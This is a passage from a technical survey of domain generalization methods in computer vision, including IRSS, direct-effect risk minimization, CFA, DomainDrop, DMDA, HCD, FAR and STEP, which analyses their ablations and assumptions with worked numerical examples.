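IRSS trains the whole network with every loss term from the start. The method has phases only in the sense that the second clustering uses features that the adversarial loss has already changed. The style clusters change occasionally, while the environments change with every batch.

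Li and colleagues removed one component at a time on PACS, using a ResNet-18 backbone and the more elaborate of their two IRM penalties.

| Version | Average accuracy | Accuracy on sketches |
|---|---|---|
| Full IRSS | 84.4% | 79.5% |
| Without the confidence term | 83.3% | 78.3% |
| Without the adversarial loss | 82.5% | 76.6% |
| Without the style clusters | 82.2% | 74.1% |
| Without the IRM penalty | 81.9% | 76.7% |
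| Ordinary training | 79.5% | 72.7% |

Removing the adversarial loss lowers the score by 1.9 points and removing the IRM penalty lowers it by 2.5, so each seems to add something that the other doesn't. The table has no error bars, so the smaller differences may be noise.

Two style clusters worked best, even though training on PACS uses three domains. Li and colleagues suggest that with more clusters, the discriminator can mistake the styles for one another in a cycle, which satisfies the adversarial loss without aligning them. When photos were the unseen domain, IRSS scored below ERM in their main comparison (94.7% against 95.7%). Li and colleagues attribute this to spurious objects that appear in photos but not in the training domains.

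We cannot tell which features are spurious from images and labels alone. Suppose two features, A and B, each match the label in 80% of images, independently of each other within each class. If we group the images by whether B matches the label, A is right 80% of the time in both groups, while B is always right in one and always wrong in the other, so B looks spurious. If we group by A instead, A looks spurious. Both features have the same statistical relationship to the label in the pooled data, so no algorithm can choose between these groupings without a further assumption.

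IRSS assumes that means and variances capture style, and that clusters in the aligned features follow spurious objects. The second assumption is harder to defend, because training also pushes $\phi$ to separate the classes, and the clusters may follow the classes instead. PACS has seven classes, and IRSS sorts each batch into five environments. If one environment contains only dogs, predicting "dog" is always correct there, so the penalty can't expose a spurious correlation. Li and colleagues support their account with heat maps that show the network focusing on the target object, but these are only indirect evidence about the clusters.

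Wang, Pan and Shi (2024), in *Domain Agnostic Conditional Invariant Predictions for Domain Generalization*, also use no domain labels. They penalise differences between the distribution of predictions on the full training data and the distributions on subsets of it. They call this Discriminant Risk Minimization (DRM), which is unrelated to the direct-effect method with the same abbreviation.

### Learning the domain in order to balance it

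In *Direct-Effect Risk Minimization for Domain Generalization*, Li, Wu and colleagues (2022) first train features that reveal the domain, whereas DANN trains features that hide it. In their example, the label "cow" or "camel" affects an image directly through the animal and indirectly through the background, because cows are more often on grass. The indirect effect changes between domains, so they try to learn it and then cancel it.

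The first phase uses images with both class and domain labels. It trains an extractor $G$ and a domain classifier $g$ to minimise

$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\mathbb{E}_{P_i}\big[\ell\big(g(G(x),\,y),\,i\big)\big].$$

The domain classifier gets the true class $y$ as well as the output of $G$. Colored MNIST shows why it needs both. In the two training domains, colour agrees with the label in 90% and 80% of images. Half the images in each domain are red, so colour alone gives no information about the domain. But a digit whose colour disagrees with its label is twice as likely to come from the second domain as from the first. Shape matches the label 75% of the time in both, so it doesn't help. To reduce the loss, $G$ has to represent colour. The signal is weak, since even the best possible classifier of this kind would identify the domain only 55% of the time.

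The second phase freezes $G$ and trains a new network on rebalanced batches. For each image, it finds the image from another class with the most similar output from $G$, such as a camel on grass for a cow on grass. It adds this partner to the batch with a probability that preserves the class proportions. The new network can be trained with ERM or any other algorithm, and only this network is needed at test time.

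Li and colleagues also rebalance the validation set in this way. Ordinary validation images from the training domains contain the same spurious correlation as the training images, so choosing a model by its accuracy on them favours models that rely on that correlation.

They tested the two uses of balancing on Colored MNIST and two other datasets. In DSprites, one coordinate of a shape's position predicts the label, and the other correlates with it spuriously. In CelebA-HB, the task is to tell whether a person has a beard, and wearing a hat is the spurious feature. The table gives accuracy on the unseen domain in which the spurious correlation reverses.

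| Dataset | ERM | Balanced validation | Balanced validation and training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colored MNIST | 10.0% | 30.7% | 69.7% |
| DSprites | 13.8% | 35.1% | 73.3% |
| CelebA-HB | 16.8% | 37.4% | 61.0% |

Balanced validation adds about 21 points on each dataset without changing the training batches. Also balancing the training batches adds much more, bringing Colored MNIST close to the 75% limit set by its label errors. CORAL's accuracy on Colored MNIST rose from 9.9% to 33.2% with balanced validation, and to 68.0% with balanced training as well. Once the batches are balanced, CORAL does no better than ERM, so its alignment loss seems to add nothing. Li and colleagues did not report balanced training with ordinary validation, so the effect of balanced training alone is unknown.

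The second phase needs the first to determine which images to pair. Pairing at random would not help, because random partners from the other class would carry the same correlation.

One condition for $G$ to find the right feature is that the feature's correlation with the label differs between training domains. If colour agreed with the label in 90% of images in both domains, it would not help predict the domain, even when combined with the label, so training would not push $G$ to represent it.

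The other condition is less obvious. Li and colleagues argue from a causal graph that the spurious feature and the label together contain all the information about the domain. This shows that the spurious feature would be a sufficient output for $G$, but not that it is the only one. Suppose Colored MNIST had no label errors, so that shape always revealed the label. $G$ could then compute from the image whether colour and label agree, and output only that. This would predict the domain just as well as colour does. But if red usually goes with high digits, the second phase would pair a red high digit with a green low digit, because colour and label agree in both, and the correlation between colour and label would remain.

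The label errors in Colored MNIST prevent this, because shape no longer predicts the label reliably and colour becomes the more useful output. Li and colleagues also plotted $G$'s outputs on CelebA. Images with the same spurious feature clustered together, which suggests that $G$ finds the intended feature there.

The method is designed for correlations that change rather than for changes in style. On PACS and OfficeHome, it scored slightly below ERM. Style alone identifies the domain in these datasets, so the second phase is likely to pair a sketch of a dog with, say, a sketch of a horse, which removes no harmful correlation. On wildlife photographs, the same kind of pairing would weaken the useful link between habitat and species.

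Large pretrained networks have the opposite strengths. Li and colleagues fitted a linear classifier to features from a large CLIP model and got 98.4% on PACS, but only 52.5% on Colored MNIST and 53.8% on CelebA-HB, averaged over the unseen domains. The direct-effect method averaged 66.1% on CelebA-HB with a much smaller ResNet-50, and 71.2% on Colored MNIST with a small network for digits.

### Perpendicular directions for class and domain

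*Enhancing Compositional Generalization via Compositional Feature Alignment* (Wang, Si and colleagues, 2024), from largely the same group as ISR, introduces Compositional Feature Alignment (CFA). CFA is designed for training data that include every class and every domain but not every combination. For example, the data might include photos of horses and sketches of dogs, but no sketches of horses. The experiments test CFA on the missing combinations, so they do not show how well it works on an unseen domain.

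CFA starts from a pretrained encoder $\phi$ whose outputs all have length 1. The first phase freezes $\phi$ and trains two linear heads, $W_1$ to predict the class and $W_2$ to predict the domain. With $n$ training images, $k$ classes and $N$ domains, it solves

$$\min_{W_1,W_2}\;\frac{1}{n}\sum_{(x,y,i)}\Big[\frac{1}{k}\,\ell\big(\beta_1W_1\phi(x),\,y\big) + \frac{\lambda}{N}\,\ell\big(\beta_2W_2\phi(x),\,i\big)\Big] \quad\text{subject to}\quad W_1W_2^\top = 0.$$

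Each row of $W_1$ and $W_2$ also has length 1, and $\beta_1$ and $\beta_2$ set the scale of the outputs. The constraint makes every class direction perpendicular to every domain direction. The second phase freezes the heads and fine-tunes $\phi$ on the same loss. The final classifier consists of $\phi$ and $W_1$.

Wang and colleagues analyse the second phase by treating the representation of each training image as a free variable. They prove that, when $\beta_1$ and $\beta_2$ are large enough, the best representations have the form

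$$\phi(x) = W_1^\top a_y + W_2^\top b_i,$$

where $a_y$ depends only on the class and $b_i$ only on the domain. The class head then ignores the domain part. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that images from missing combinations may not follow this structure even if all the training images do.

The theorem requires only that each class and each domain occur somewhere in training, which is not enough to identify the separation. Suppose the training data contain only photos of dogs and sketches of cats. Class and domain are then the same variable, and the formula holds whichever features $W_1$ uses. If we add photos of cats, comparing them with the dog photos shows the effect of class, and comparing them with the cat sketches shows the effect of style. Adding the two effects predicts how the network should represent a sketch of a dog, but only if style changes the representations of dogs and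 cats in the same way.

*Curriculum Domain Generalization for Computer Vision* (Serpoosh, 2025) uses a similar additive structure. The thesis builds on ADRMX, which splits features into domain-invariant and domain-specific parts and mixes representations of the same class across domains.

Even training on every combination of label and domain does not guarantee that CFA will separate label information from domain information in an unseen domain. CFA has no data to learn the new domain's directions from, and those directions may not be perpendicular to $W_1$.

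Wang and colleagues tested CFA on OfficeHome, which has 65 classes of everyday objects in four styles. They held out the 20% of class-style combinations on which CLIP did worst without fine-tuning. The table shows accuracy on these held-out combinations with CLIP as the encoder.

| Method | OfficeHome accuracy |
|---|---|
| CLIP without fine-tuning | 50.3% |
| Class head first, then fine-tuning | 43.9% |
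| Ordinary fine-tuning | 51.0% |
| Fine-tuning with balanced domain–class combinations | 52.2% |
| CFA | 54.3% |

Averaging the fine-tuned weights with CLIP's original weights raised CFA to 56.9% and ordinary fine-tuning to 52.5%.

Training a class head first and then fine-tuning is the closest comparison to CFA without its domain head, and it scored 10.4 points lower than CFA. This difference does not isolate the effect of the orthogonality constraint, because that method also keeps training its class head in the second phase. None of the ablations removes only the constraint.

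The ablations do cover other parts of the method:

- **Freezing the heads.** When Wang and colleagues let the heads change during the second phase, accuracy on held-out combinations changed by at most 0.6 points on any of four datasets. Freezing therefore makes little difference.
- **The domain loss in the second phase.** Setting $\lambda$ to zero did no harm on FMoW, a set of satellite images, so the main experiments leave this loss out.
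- **Length of training.** Extending the first phase from 6,000 to 10,000 steps lowered accuracy from 54.3% to 52.1% on OfficeHome. Extending the second from 3 epochs to 10 lowered it to 52.2%.

Without the domain loss, domain labels can influence the final model only through the class head from the first phase. The theorem also no longer applies to the objective. The class loss alone is lowest when the representations have no domain part, so a long second phase would tend to erase the domain information instead of storing it in separate directions.

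The gain also varies with the dataset and encoder. On DomainNet with CLIP, CFA scored 7.3% and ordinary fine-tuning scored 7.5%. With DINOv2, an encoder trained on images without labels, CFA scored 39.2% on OfficeHome, below the 40.0% of a linear classifier on frozen features.

Teterwak, Saito and colleagues argue in *Is Large-Scale Pretraining the Secret to Good Domain Generalization?* (2024) that accuracy is high only when a model's representations of images and of their class names are well matched. The DomainNet result fits this view. Wang and colleagues chose the test combinations because CLIP did badly on them. Its accuracy was 6.6% before fine-tuning, and CFA raised this by less than one percentage point.

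### How errors pass between phases

Small errors in the first phase of the direct-effect method can become much larger in the second. In the two training domains of Colored MNIST, for example, colour agrees with the label in 85% of images on average. If most high digits are red, balancing a red high digit in the second phase requires a red low digit, but only 15% of low digits are red.

Now suppose that $G$ identifies colour correctly 90% of the time, with independent errors. Among the low digits that it identifies as red, only 61% are red, because green low digits are much more common. The other 39% are green, and pairing with them preserves the spurious correlation. The table gives the result for several levels of accuracy, assuming equal class sizes and one partner for each image.

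| Colours that $G$ identifies correctly | Images whose colour agrees with the label after balancing |
|---|---|
| 100% | 50% |
| 95% | 61% |
| 90% | 68% |
| 80% | 77% |

At 50%, colour is useless for predicting the label, as intended. With 80% of colours correct, it is again a better predictor than shape, which is right 75% of the time. The 69.7% accuracy in the actual experiment suggests that $G$ made few such errors.

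The balanced validation set cannot reliably catch these mistakes because it depends on the same $G$. If $G$ misses a spurious feature altogether, that feature stays correlated with the label in both the training batches and the validation set, so model selection favours networks that use it. A separate set of images with known backgrounds would be a better check.

Wang and colleagues measured how first-phase errors affect CFA's final accuracy by replacing the true domain labels in OfficeHome with CLIP's guesses, which are right about 61.5% of the time. Accuracy on held-out combinations fell from 54.3% to 52.0%, so CFA lost 2.3 points of its 3.3-point advantage over ordinary fine-tuning. Using only 10% of the true labels lowered accuracy by just 0.9 points, so a few accurate domain labels were more useful than a complete but unreliable set.

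The main risk for IRSS is that some style remains after the adversarial step. *Guidance Not Obstruction* (2024) reports that several domain-related clusters still appear within each class on PACS, even with alignment methods. If the same happens in IRSS, its second clustering could sort images by style again, and the IRM penalty would then act on style a second time instead of on the spurious objects. IRSS updates the environments with every batch, so better alignment later in training can improve them and partly correct the problem. Running a domain probe on the aligned features and checking what each environment contains would show whether the clustering still follows style.

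Methods that imitate new domains can fail in a different way, by changing label information along with domain information. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (Robey, 2025) describes a method that first learns transformations from one training domain to another, then trains a classifier to be invariant to them. If a learned transformation makes a dog look like a cat, the second phase trains the classifier to ignore features that distinguish dogs from cats.

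*Prompt Disentanglement via Language Guidance and Representation Alignment for Domain Generalization* (2025) limits this risk. It first trains a domain-invariant prompt, a set of learned inputs to a pretrained vision model. It then simulates the most damaging styles and aligns the representations of the restyled images with those of the originals. The simulation changes only the mean and variance of the features, which makes it less likely to alter an image's content and therefore its class, but it covers only the kinds of style that IRSS can also detect.

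Even an accurate first phase can miss a feature like coat colour in the earlier cat and dog example. *Causal-Driven Feature Evaluation for Cross-Domain Image Classification* (2026) also notes that stable features need not be causally useful. *Dual-stream Feature Augmentation for Domain Generalization* (2024) constructs difficult features during training to expose non-causal information hidden among the domain-invariant features.

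A first phase can also remove useful information. The direct-effect method avoids losing it permanently because its second phase trains a new network on the original images. IRSS has no such safeguard. *Feature Alignment and Restoration for Domain Generalization and Adaptation* (2020) recovers useful information from what alignment discards.

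## Pruning unstable features and restoring useful ones

Alignment can remove too little domain information or too much label information, as it did at different alignment strengths in the earlier PACS experiment. Some methods therefore add a step that selects features before or after aligning them. Pruning methods remove or weaken suspect *channels*, which are the feature maps in a convolutional layer that each respond to one kind of pattern. Restoration methods recover useful information after alignment discards it, or prevent alignment from discarding it.

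### Dropping channels that reveal the domain

In *DomainDrop*, Guo, Qi and Shi (2023) first measured how much each channel's activation varies between domains. They trained a network on PACS with sketches as the unseen domain, averaged each channel's activation over the images in each domain, and took the standard deviation of those averages. Many channels varied widely, and Guo and colleagues expect such channels to behave abnormally in a new domain.

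The score that DomainDrop uses in training is different. A small domain classifier averages each channel over the image and applies one linear layer to predict the domain. For an image from domain $i$, let $z_j$ be the average activation of channel $j$, and let $v_{ij}$ be the classifier's weight on that channel for domain $i$. The score is

$$s_j = v_{ij}\,z_j,$$

the channel's contribution to the correct domain prediction. Each training step then works as follows:

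1. Pick one of the network's four main blocks at random and compute the scores of its channels.
2. Draw a random number $r_j$ between 0 and 1 for each channel and compute the key $k_j = r_j^{1/s_j}$.
3. Set the third of the channels with the largest keys to zero.
4. Repeat the draw for the same image, and penalise any difference between the two resulting predictions.

At test time, the network uses all its channels.

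The table shows an example with invented numbers for a layer with four channels. The image is a photo whose activations equal the photo averages. The method drops one channel, so the chance of dropping channel $j$ is its share of the total score.

| Channel | Average in photos | Average in art | Average in cartoons | Standard deviation | Weight for "photo" | Score | Chance of being dropped |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
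| A | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 0 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 10% |
| B | 1.5 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.57 | 0.8 | 1.2 | 60% |
| C | 0.5 | 1.7 | 0.5 | 0.57 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 5% |
| D | 1.0 | 0.7 | 0.4 | 0.24 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 25% |

Channel B's score is $0.8 \times 1.5 = 1.2$, out of a total of 2.0. If the random numbers are 0.9, 0.4, 0.5 and 0.6, the keys are 0.59, 0.47, 0.001 and 0.36, so this time the method drops A.

The score doesn't always match the variation between domains. B and C vary equally, but C is mostly active in art, so the method rarely drops it for a photo. A doesn't vary at all, yet the method is twice as likely to drop it as to drop C. Adding 0.5 to A's weight for every domain would raise its score to 1.2 without changing any domain prediction, because the predictions depend only on differences between the domains' totals. An implementation also has to shift or clip negative scores, because they give keys above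 1, which would make the method drop those channels first.

Guo and colleagues tested the components with a ResNet-18 backbone:

| Version | PACS | OfficeHome |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 81.0% | 63.6% |
| Dropping in every block, each with probability 0.5 | 85.1% | 65.3% |
| The same, with the penalty on differing predictions | 85.7% | 65.9% |
| Dropping in one random block at a time | 85.9% | 66.0% |
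| Full DomainDrop | 86.7% | 66.6% |

Dropping channels provides most of the gain. On PACS, this first step improved accuracy by 4.1 points. Nearly three quarters of that improvement came from sketches, where accuracy rose from 71.7% to 83.2%. Accuracy on photos barely changed.

Whether the choice of channels matters is less clear, because the ablation has no version that drops random channels on the same schedule. Guo and colleagues list 84.5% on PACS for PLACE, which drops channels at random, and 85.2% for RSC, which mutes the most *predictive* features. The simplest version of DomainDrop scored 85.1%. The comparison is rough because the training set-ups differ, but much of the gain may come from heavy dropout of any kind. DomainDrop also stayed more than four points above ordinary training whether it dropped 16% of channels or 67%.

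Measuring the features gives better support for targeting. The average per-channel distance between the unseen domain and the training domains was 7.25 for ordinary training, 6.17 for PLACE and 4.09 for DomainDrop, though smaller activations would also reduce this distance. The domain classifier also sits behind a gradient reversal layer with a weight of 0.25. Guo and colleagues say this layer cuts off the classifier's gradients, but it only reverses them. The network may therefore also be trained with a mild form of DANN, which the ablation never removes.

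### Pruning by class, then aligning

In *Rethinking Domain Generalization*, Long, Zhou and colleagues (2023) propose DMDA, a method that prunes unstable channels before alignment and doesn't use domain labels for the pruning. They observed that dog images from an unseen domain often activate channels that dog images from the training domains rarely activate, and they treat those channels as unstable.

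The pruning rule again uses something other than the motivating measurement. An auxiliary classifier with a single linear layer predicts the class from the average activation of each channel. Let $u_{c,j}$ be its weight on channel $j$ for class $c$. The mask for class $c$ is

$$M_{c,j} = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } u_{c,j} > Q_q(u_c),\\ 0 & \text{otherwise,}\end{cases}$$

where $Q_q(u_c)$ is the $q$-th percentile of the weights for that class. Long and colleagues try values of $q$ from 30 to 50, so the method removes between 30% and 50% of the channels. It uses the true class to choose the mask in training and a predicted class at test time.

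A low weight shows that a channel contributes little to predicting the class in the training data, not that the channel is unstable. In the earlier two-feature example, the best training weights are 1 on the stable feature $x_1$ and 2 on the unstable feature $x_2$, so pruning the lower-weighted half removes $x_1$. When $x_2$ reverses, accuracy is 2.3%, compared with 9.0% for the rule that uses both features. Pruning can work as intended only if a spurious channel's relationship to the class varies enough across the training domains to reduce its weight.

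The mask also leaks the label in training, because later layers can learn to infer the class from the pattern of zeroed channels. At test time, a wrong prediction selects the wrong mask, which may remove channels needed to identify the correct class. In Long and colleagues' plots, the pruned features form tight clusters by class, but some of that clustering could arise because images with the same predicted class share a mask.

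The alignment step tries to work at a finer level than the class. Long and colleagues point out that one picture may show a running dog and another only a dog's head. Forcing their features together could erase the body and legs. DMDA therefore trains a small network $E_i$, called an expert, for each training domain. Its first layer predicts class scores, and its second turns those scores into a vector the same size as the representation $z$. Two dogs can get different vectors if, say, one looks slightly more like a horse. A domain classifier $g$ then receives the sum of the two vectors, and training solves

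$$\min_{\phi}\,\max_{g}\;\sum_{i=1}^{N}\mathbb{E}_{P_i}\big[\log g_i\big(z + E_i(z)\big)\big],$$

where $g_i$ is the predicted probability of domain $i$. This is DANN with the expert's vector added to the representation.

Long and colleagues prove that an idealised version reaches its optimum when $z$ and the expert's vector have the same joint distribution in every domain. The distribution of $z$ alone must then match across domains too, so the ideal solution is at least as strict as DANN's and has the same problem when class proportions differ between domains. The version they train may be looser, because it matches only the sum, and the experts can adjust their vectors to offset differences in $z$.

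They tested each step separately with a ResNet-50:

| Version | PACS | VLCS | OfficeHome | TerraIncognita | DomainNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 85.5% | 77.5% | 66.5% | 46.1% | 43.0% |
| Pruning only | 86.7% | 78.4% | 68.7% | 48.5% | 45.1% |
| Alignment only | 86.9% | 78.6% | 67.7% | 48.9% | 44.2% |
| Both (DMDA) | 88.1% | 79.4% | 69.4% | 49.5% | 45.8% |

On average, pruning adds 1.8 points, alignment adds 1.5 and the two together add 2.7, so the steps mostly complement each other. The table has no error bars. Pruning alone also beat ordinary dropout on all five datasets, by 0.1 points on VLCS and 3.9 on OfficeHome. (The published comparison table lists the full method's scores in the row for pruning. These differences use the scores for pruning alone.)

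Pruning also helped other alignment methods on PACS. Without retuning, it raised DANN's accuracy from 83.7% to 85.7% and CDANN's from 84.6% to 86.4%. However, in all four combinations that Long and colleagues tried, accuracy fell by 0.1 to 1.5 points on photos and rose on cartoons and sketches.

### Combining domain and class information

Neither DomainDrop's score nor DMDA's is enough to identify a robust feature, because a channel that varies between domains may still predict the label, and a stable channel may be useless. In the wildlife photographs, a channel that responds to savanna helps predict both the camera and the species, so DomainDrop would tend to remove it and DMDA would tend to keep it. A channel that responds to the direction the animal faces helps predict neither, so DomainDrop would tend to keep it and DMDA would tend to remove it.

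Guo and colleagues take the poor results of DMG, an earlier method that keeps some domain-specific features, as evidence against keeping them. DMG scored 81.5% on PACS, compared with 81.0% for ordinary training, and they suggest that nobody can guarantee such features will help in an unseen domain. That is true, but PACS favours their argument because its domains differ mainly in drawing style. In experiments by Gao and colleagues, habitat remained useful when the cameras were new.

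Hierarchical Causal Dropout, or HCD, uses both kinds of information to learn the mask. Pei, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Learning domain-invariant features through channel-level sparsification for Out-Of Distribution Generalization*, pass the channel averages $z$ through a small network that outputs a gate between 0 and 1 for each channel:

$$m = \sigma\big(W_2\,\mathrm{ReLU}(\mathrm{BN}(W_1z))\big), \qquad \hat z = z\odot m.$$

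Here $\mathrm{BN}$ is batch normalisation, $\sigma$ is the logistic function and $\odot$ multiplies entry by entry. $W_1$ maps $z$ to fewer dimensions, so the gates depend on a compressed summary of the image. Ordinary dropout then removes a random 20% of the gated channels, so that the classifier can't rely on any single channel.

The loss penalises the mutual information between $\hat z$ and the domain $D$, rewards the mutual information between $\hat z$ and the label, and penalises the average gate, $\|m\|_1/C$ for $C$ channels. To estimate the domain term from a batch of $n$ images, HCD builds a matrix $K_z$ of similarities between their features, and a matrix $K_D$ of similarities between their domain labels. It scales each matrix so that its diagonal sums to 1. With the entropy $S(K) = -\log_2 \mathrm{tr}(K^2)$, the estimate is

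$$I(\hat z;D) = S(K_z) + S(K_D) - S\!\left(\frac{K_z\odot K_D}{\mathrm{tr}(K_z\odot K_D)}\right).$$

Suppose a batch has four images: a cat and a dog from each of two domains. Let similarity be 1 within a group and 0 otherwise. If the features group the images by domain, all three entropies are 1 bit, and the estimate is $1 + 1 - 1 = 1$ bit. If the features group them by class, the last entropy is 2 bits, and the estimate is $1 + 1 - 2 = 0$. So only the domain grouping is penalised.

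The estimate is less useful when there are many domains. HCD uses batches of 32, and iWildCam has 243 training cameras. If all 32 images came from different cameras, the last two entropies would both be 5 bits and cancel out. Only $S(K_z)$ would be left, so the loss would penalise any variety in the features, including differences between species.

Two other parts of the loss counteract this. The first rewards label information. The second keeps the representations of original and restyled images close, while requiring each dimension to retain some variance. HCD restyles images by swapping the mean and standard deviation of the feature maps between them. The gating losses start with small weights so the network can learn to classify before the gates begin to close. During training, the weight on the domain penalty rises from 0.5 to 5.0, and the weight on the gates from 0.005 to 0.1.

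The gate penalty does not guarantee a sparse mask, because the logistic function never reaches zero. The network can also shrink all the gates together and compensate with larger weights in the classifier.

Pei and colleagues compared HCD features with ERM features under four further training objectives, including IRM and GroupDRO. On Camelyon17, HCD features scored 84.3–86.6%, compared with 71.6–76.1% for ERM features. On iWildCam, HCD features scored 31.1–33.1% and ERM features 28.5–28.8%. The HCD results on Camelyon17 also varied less over five runs, with standard deviations of 1.7–3.0 points, compared with 6.5–9.3 for ERM features.

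These gains are substantial, but Pei and colleagues report no ablation of HCD's components, so we can't attribute the gains to the masks. Style swapping is another plausible explanation on Camelyon17. It resembles the stain-colour changes that worked well for Gao and colleagues, who did not prune any channels.

### Recovering information after alignment

Restoration is based on the opposite assumption, that alignment has removed too much. *Feature Alignment and Restoration for Domain Generalization and Adaptation* gives the example of horses and sheep. Shape is common to photos, paintings and sketches, so alignment tends to preserve it. Texture also distinguishes the two animals in photos and paintings, but alignment tends to discard it.

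The method, FAR, divides the feature map $F$ in two stages. First, a set of gates selects the part to align, $A$, and an alignment loss matches the mean and variance of $A$ across domains. The remainder is $R = F - A$. A second set of gates, $G(R)$, then splits the remainder into a useful part and a useless part:

$$R^+ = G(R)\odot R, \qquad R^- = (1 - G(R))\odot R.$$

The classifier receives $A + R^+$. Suppose one entry of $F$ is 2.0. If the first gate is 0.25, it keeps $A = 0.5$ and removes $R = 1.5$. If the second gate is 0.8, it restores $R^+ = 1.2$, so the classifier receives 1.7.

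The alignment loss updates only the first set of gates. It does not directly train the backbone that produces $F$ to erase domain information, so the discarded part remains available for the second stage.

To train the second set of gates, FAR compares how uncertain the classifier is about three versions of the features. Let $H(\cdot)$ be the entropy of its predicted class probabilities. The loss is

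$$\mathrm{softplus}\big(H(A+R^+) - H(A)\big) + \mathrm{softplus}\big(H(A) - H(A+R^-)\big),$$

where $\mathrm{softplus}(t) = \ln(1+e^t)$ increases with $t$. Adding the useful part should make predictions more certain, and adding the useless part should make them less certain.

However, certainty in the training domains is a weak test of robustness. For example, the sea behind a gull also makes the prediction "water bird" more certain in most training photos. If alignment removed the sea feature because its correlation with the label differed between domains, this loss could restore it.

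The ablations use domain adaptation rather than domain generalisation. The datasets are Digit-Five, which combines five collections of digits, and a subset of DomainNet.

| Version | Digit-Five | mini-DomainNet |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 77.7% | 53.1% |
| Aligning all features | 82.5% | 53.8% |
| Aligning selected features | 85.9% | 54.9% |
| Adding restoration, without the entropy loss | 88.9% | 55.9% |
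| Full FAR | 90.4% | 57.0% |

Restoration and its entropy loss together raised accuracy by 4.5 points on Digit-Five and 2.1 on mini-DomainNet. Some of this gain may come from another part of FAR, in which a separate classifier for each training domain guides the final one. Removing that guidance lowered accuracy on Digit-Five by 0.8 points.

The measured divergence between the domains' features fell sharply after alignment and rose again after restoration. Restoration still improved accuracy, so minimising the differences between domains was not the best target in these experiments.

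There is much less evidence for domain generalisation, where FAR raised accuracy from 79.5% to 81.7% on PACS and from 64.7% to 66.0% on OfficeHome. *Feature Alignment and Restoration for Domain Generalization and Adaptation* does not test alignment without restoration in this setting, so the contribution of restoration is unknown. Accuracy rose by 5.5 points on sketches but fell by 0.8 on the photographic domain in each benchmark. DMDA's pruning had a similar effect on PACS. Accuracy may have fallen on photographs because the backbones were pretrained on them, so the original features already suit them and any selection is likely to lose useful information.

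### Protecting weak features from fine-tuning

Useful features can also disappear without any alignment. Fine-tuning a pretrained network on class labels strengthens the features that best separate the training classes and can suppress the rest. Zhao, Zhang and Chen (2024), in *Preserving Silent Features for Domain Generalization*, call the strengthened features dominant and the suppressed ones silent. In their example, colour distinguishes basketballs from baseballs in photos but is useless in sketches, where the ball's texture is more informative.

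They analyse a model in which both kinds of feature follow normal distributions with variance $\sigma^2$ in each dimension. The dominant features have mean $y\mu_d$ in every domain. The silent features have mean $y\mu_s$ in training and $y\gamma\mu_s$ in the unseen domain. If a representation keeps the dominant features in full and scales the mean of the silent ones by $a$, between 0 and 1, the accuracy of the best training-domain classifier on the unseen domain is

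$$\Phi\!\left(\frac{\|\mu_d\|^2 + \gamma a^2\|\mu_s\|^2}{\sigma\sqrt{\|\mu_d\|^2 + a^2\|\mu_s\|^2}}\right).$$

Let $\|\mu_d\| = 1$, $\|\mu_s\| = 0.5$ and $\sigma = 1$, and let $\gamma$ be the strength of the silent features in the unseen domain relative to training. Dropping these features gives 84.1% accuracy in any unseen domain. Keeping them gives 94.1% if they are three times as strong as in training ($\gamma = 3$), 81.4% if they become uninformative ($\gamma = 0$), and 74.9% if they reverse ($\gamma = -1$). Keeping them improves accuracy as long as they retain more than about 47% of their training strength ($\gamma > 0.47$).

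The model assumes that the dominant features never change between domains. The basketball example contradicts this, since colour is dominant in photos but fails in sketches. Preserving silent features may therefore help more than the formula indicates.

The method, STEP, has three parts:

1. Start from a network pretrained by self-supervised contrastive learning, which uses no class labels and learns to tell individual images apart. This should give it more features that vary within a class. The main experiments use a method called SwAV.
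2. Freeze the backbone and train only the final classifier. Fine-tuning through an untrained classifier would send large, poorly directed updates into the backbone.
3. Fine-tune the whole network and average its weights over many training steps, a technique called SWAD.

The ablation compares SwAV with ordinary supervised pretraining on the same images. The figures are averages over the five benchmarks Long and colleagues used.

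| Fine-tuning method | Supervised pretraining | SwAV pretraining |
|---|---|---|
| ERM | 64.0% | 62.8% |
| Training the classifier first | 64.1% | 64.9% |
| Weight averaging | 66.5% | 66.3% |
| Both (STEP) | 66.6% | 67.8% |

Training the classifier first adds 2.1 points with SwAV pretraining but only 0.1 with supervised pretraining. Combined with weight averaging, it adds 1.5 points with SwAV and 0.1 with supervised pretraining. We would expect this if SwAV has more features that fine-tuning can destroy. Weight averaging gives a larger gain than training the classifier first, but it helps both kinds of pretraining.

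Other pretraining methods give mixed support. MoCo v2, which also pushes different images apart, reached 67.1% with STEP, while Barlow Twins, which does not, reached only 65.1%. Zhao and colleagues attribute the difference to comparisons between images of the same class, though the methods also differ in other ways.

The benefit of SwAV pretraining also depends on the shift. On TerraIncognita, STEP scored 55.6% with SwAV and 51.2% with supervised pretraining. On OfficeHome, whose images are closer to the pretraining data, supervised pretraining did better, with 70.8% against 68.6% for SwAV. Zhao and colleagues chose the hyperparameters with test-domain data, which probably inflates these scores.

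Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that they have no explicit definition of a silent feature and can't tell which ones will generalise. STEP also doesn't compare domains, so it can't remove spurious silent features. Adding CORAL, which does compare domains, raised average accuracy from 67.8% to 68.3% and OfficeHome accuracy from 68.6% to 70.8%, so protecting weak features and aligning domains can work together.

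## Choosing the order of alignment

Most staged methods add a new loss with each stage, so a higher score may come from the loss rather than the staging. Order could still matter, because training a deep network is not guaranteed to find the lowest value of the final objective, and the solution it reaches can depend on the earlier steps. Only experiments can show whether order matters, and they have to keep the losses, data and tuning the same and change only when or where alignment happens.

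### Delaying the alignment penalty

The simplest choice is when to start alignment. *How Does Distribution Matching Help Domain Generalization* (Dong, Gong and colleagues, 2024) proposes inter-domain distribution matching (IDM), which aligns both the representations and the final classifier's gradients across domains. IDM applies the gradient penalty only after a warm-up period.

Their theory explains why they use both kinds of alignment. Let $\theta$ be the trained weights, and let $L_{\text{train}}$ and $L_{\text{test}}$ be the expected losses on the training and unseen domains. They prove a bound of the form

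$$\Pr\{|L_{\text{test}}-L_{\text{train}}|\ge\varepsilon\} \le \frac{1}{\varepsilon}\Big[\frac{a}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\sqrt{I(\theta;D_i)} + b\sqrt{I(z;D)} + cL^*\Big],$$

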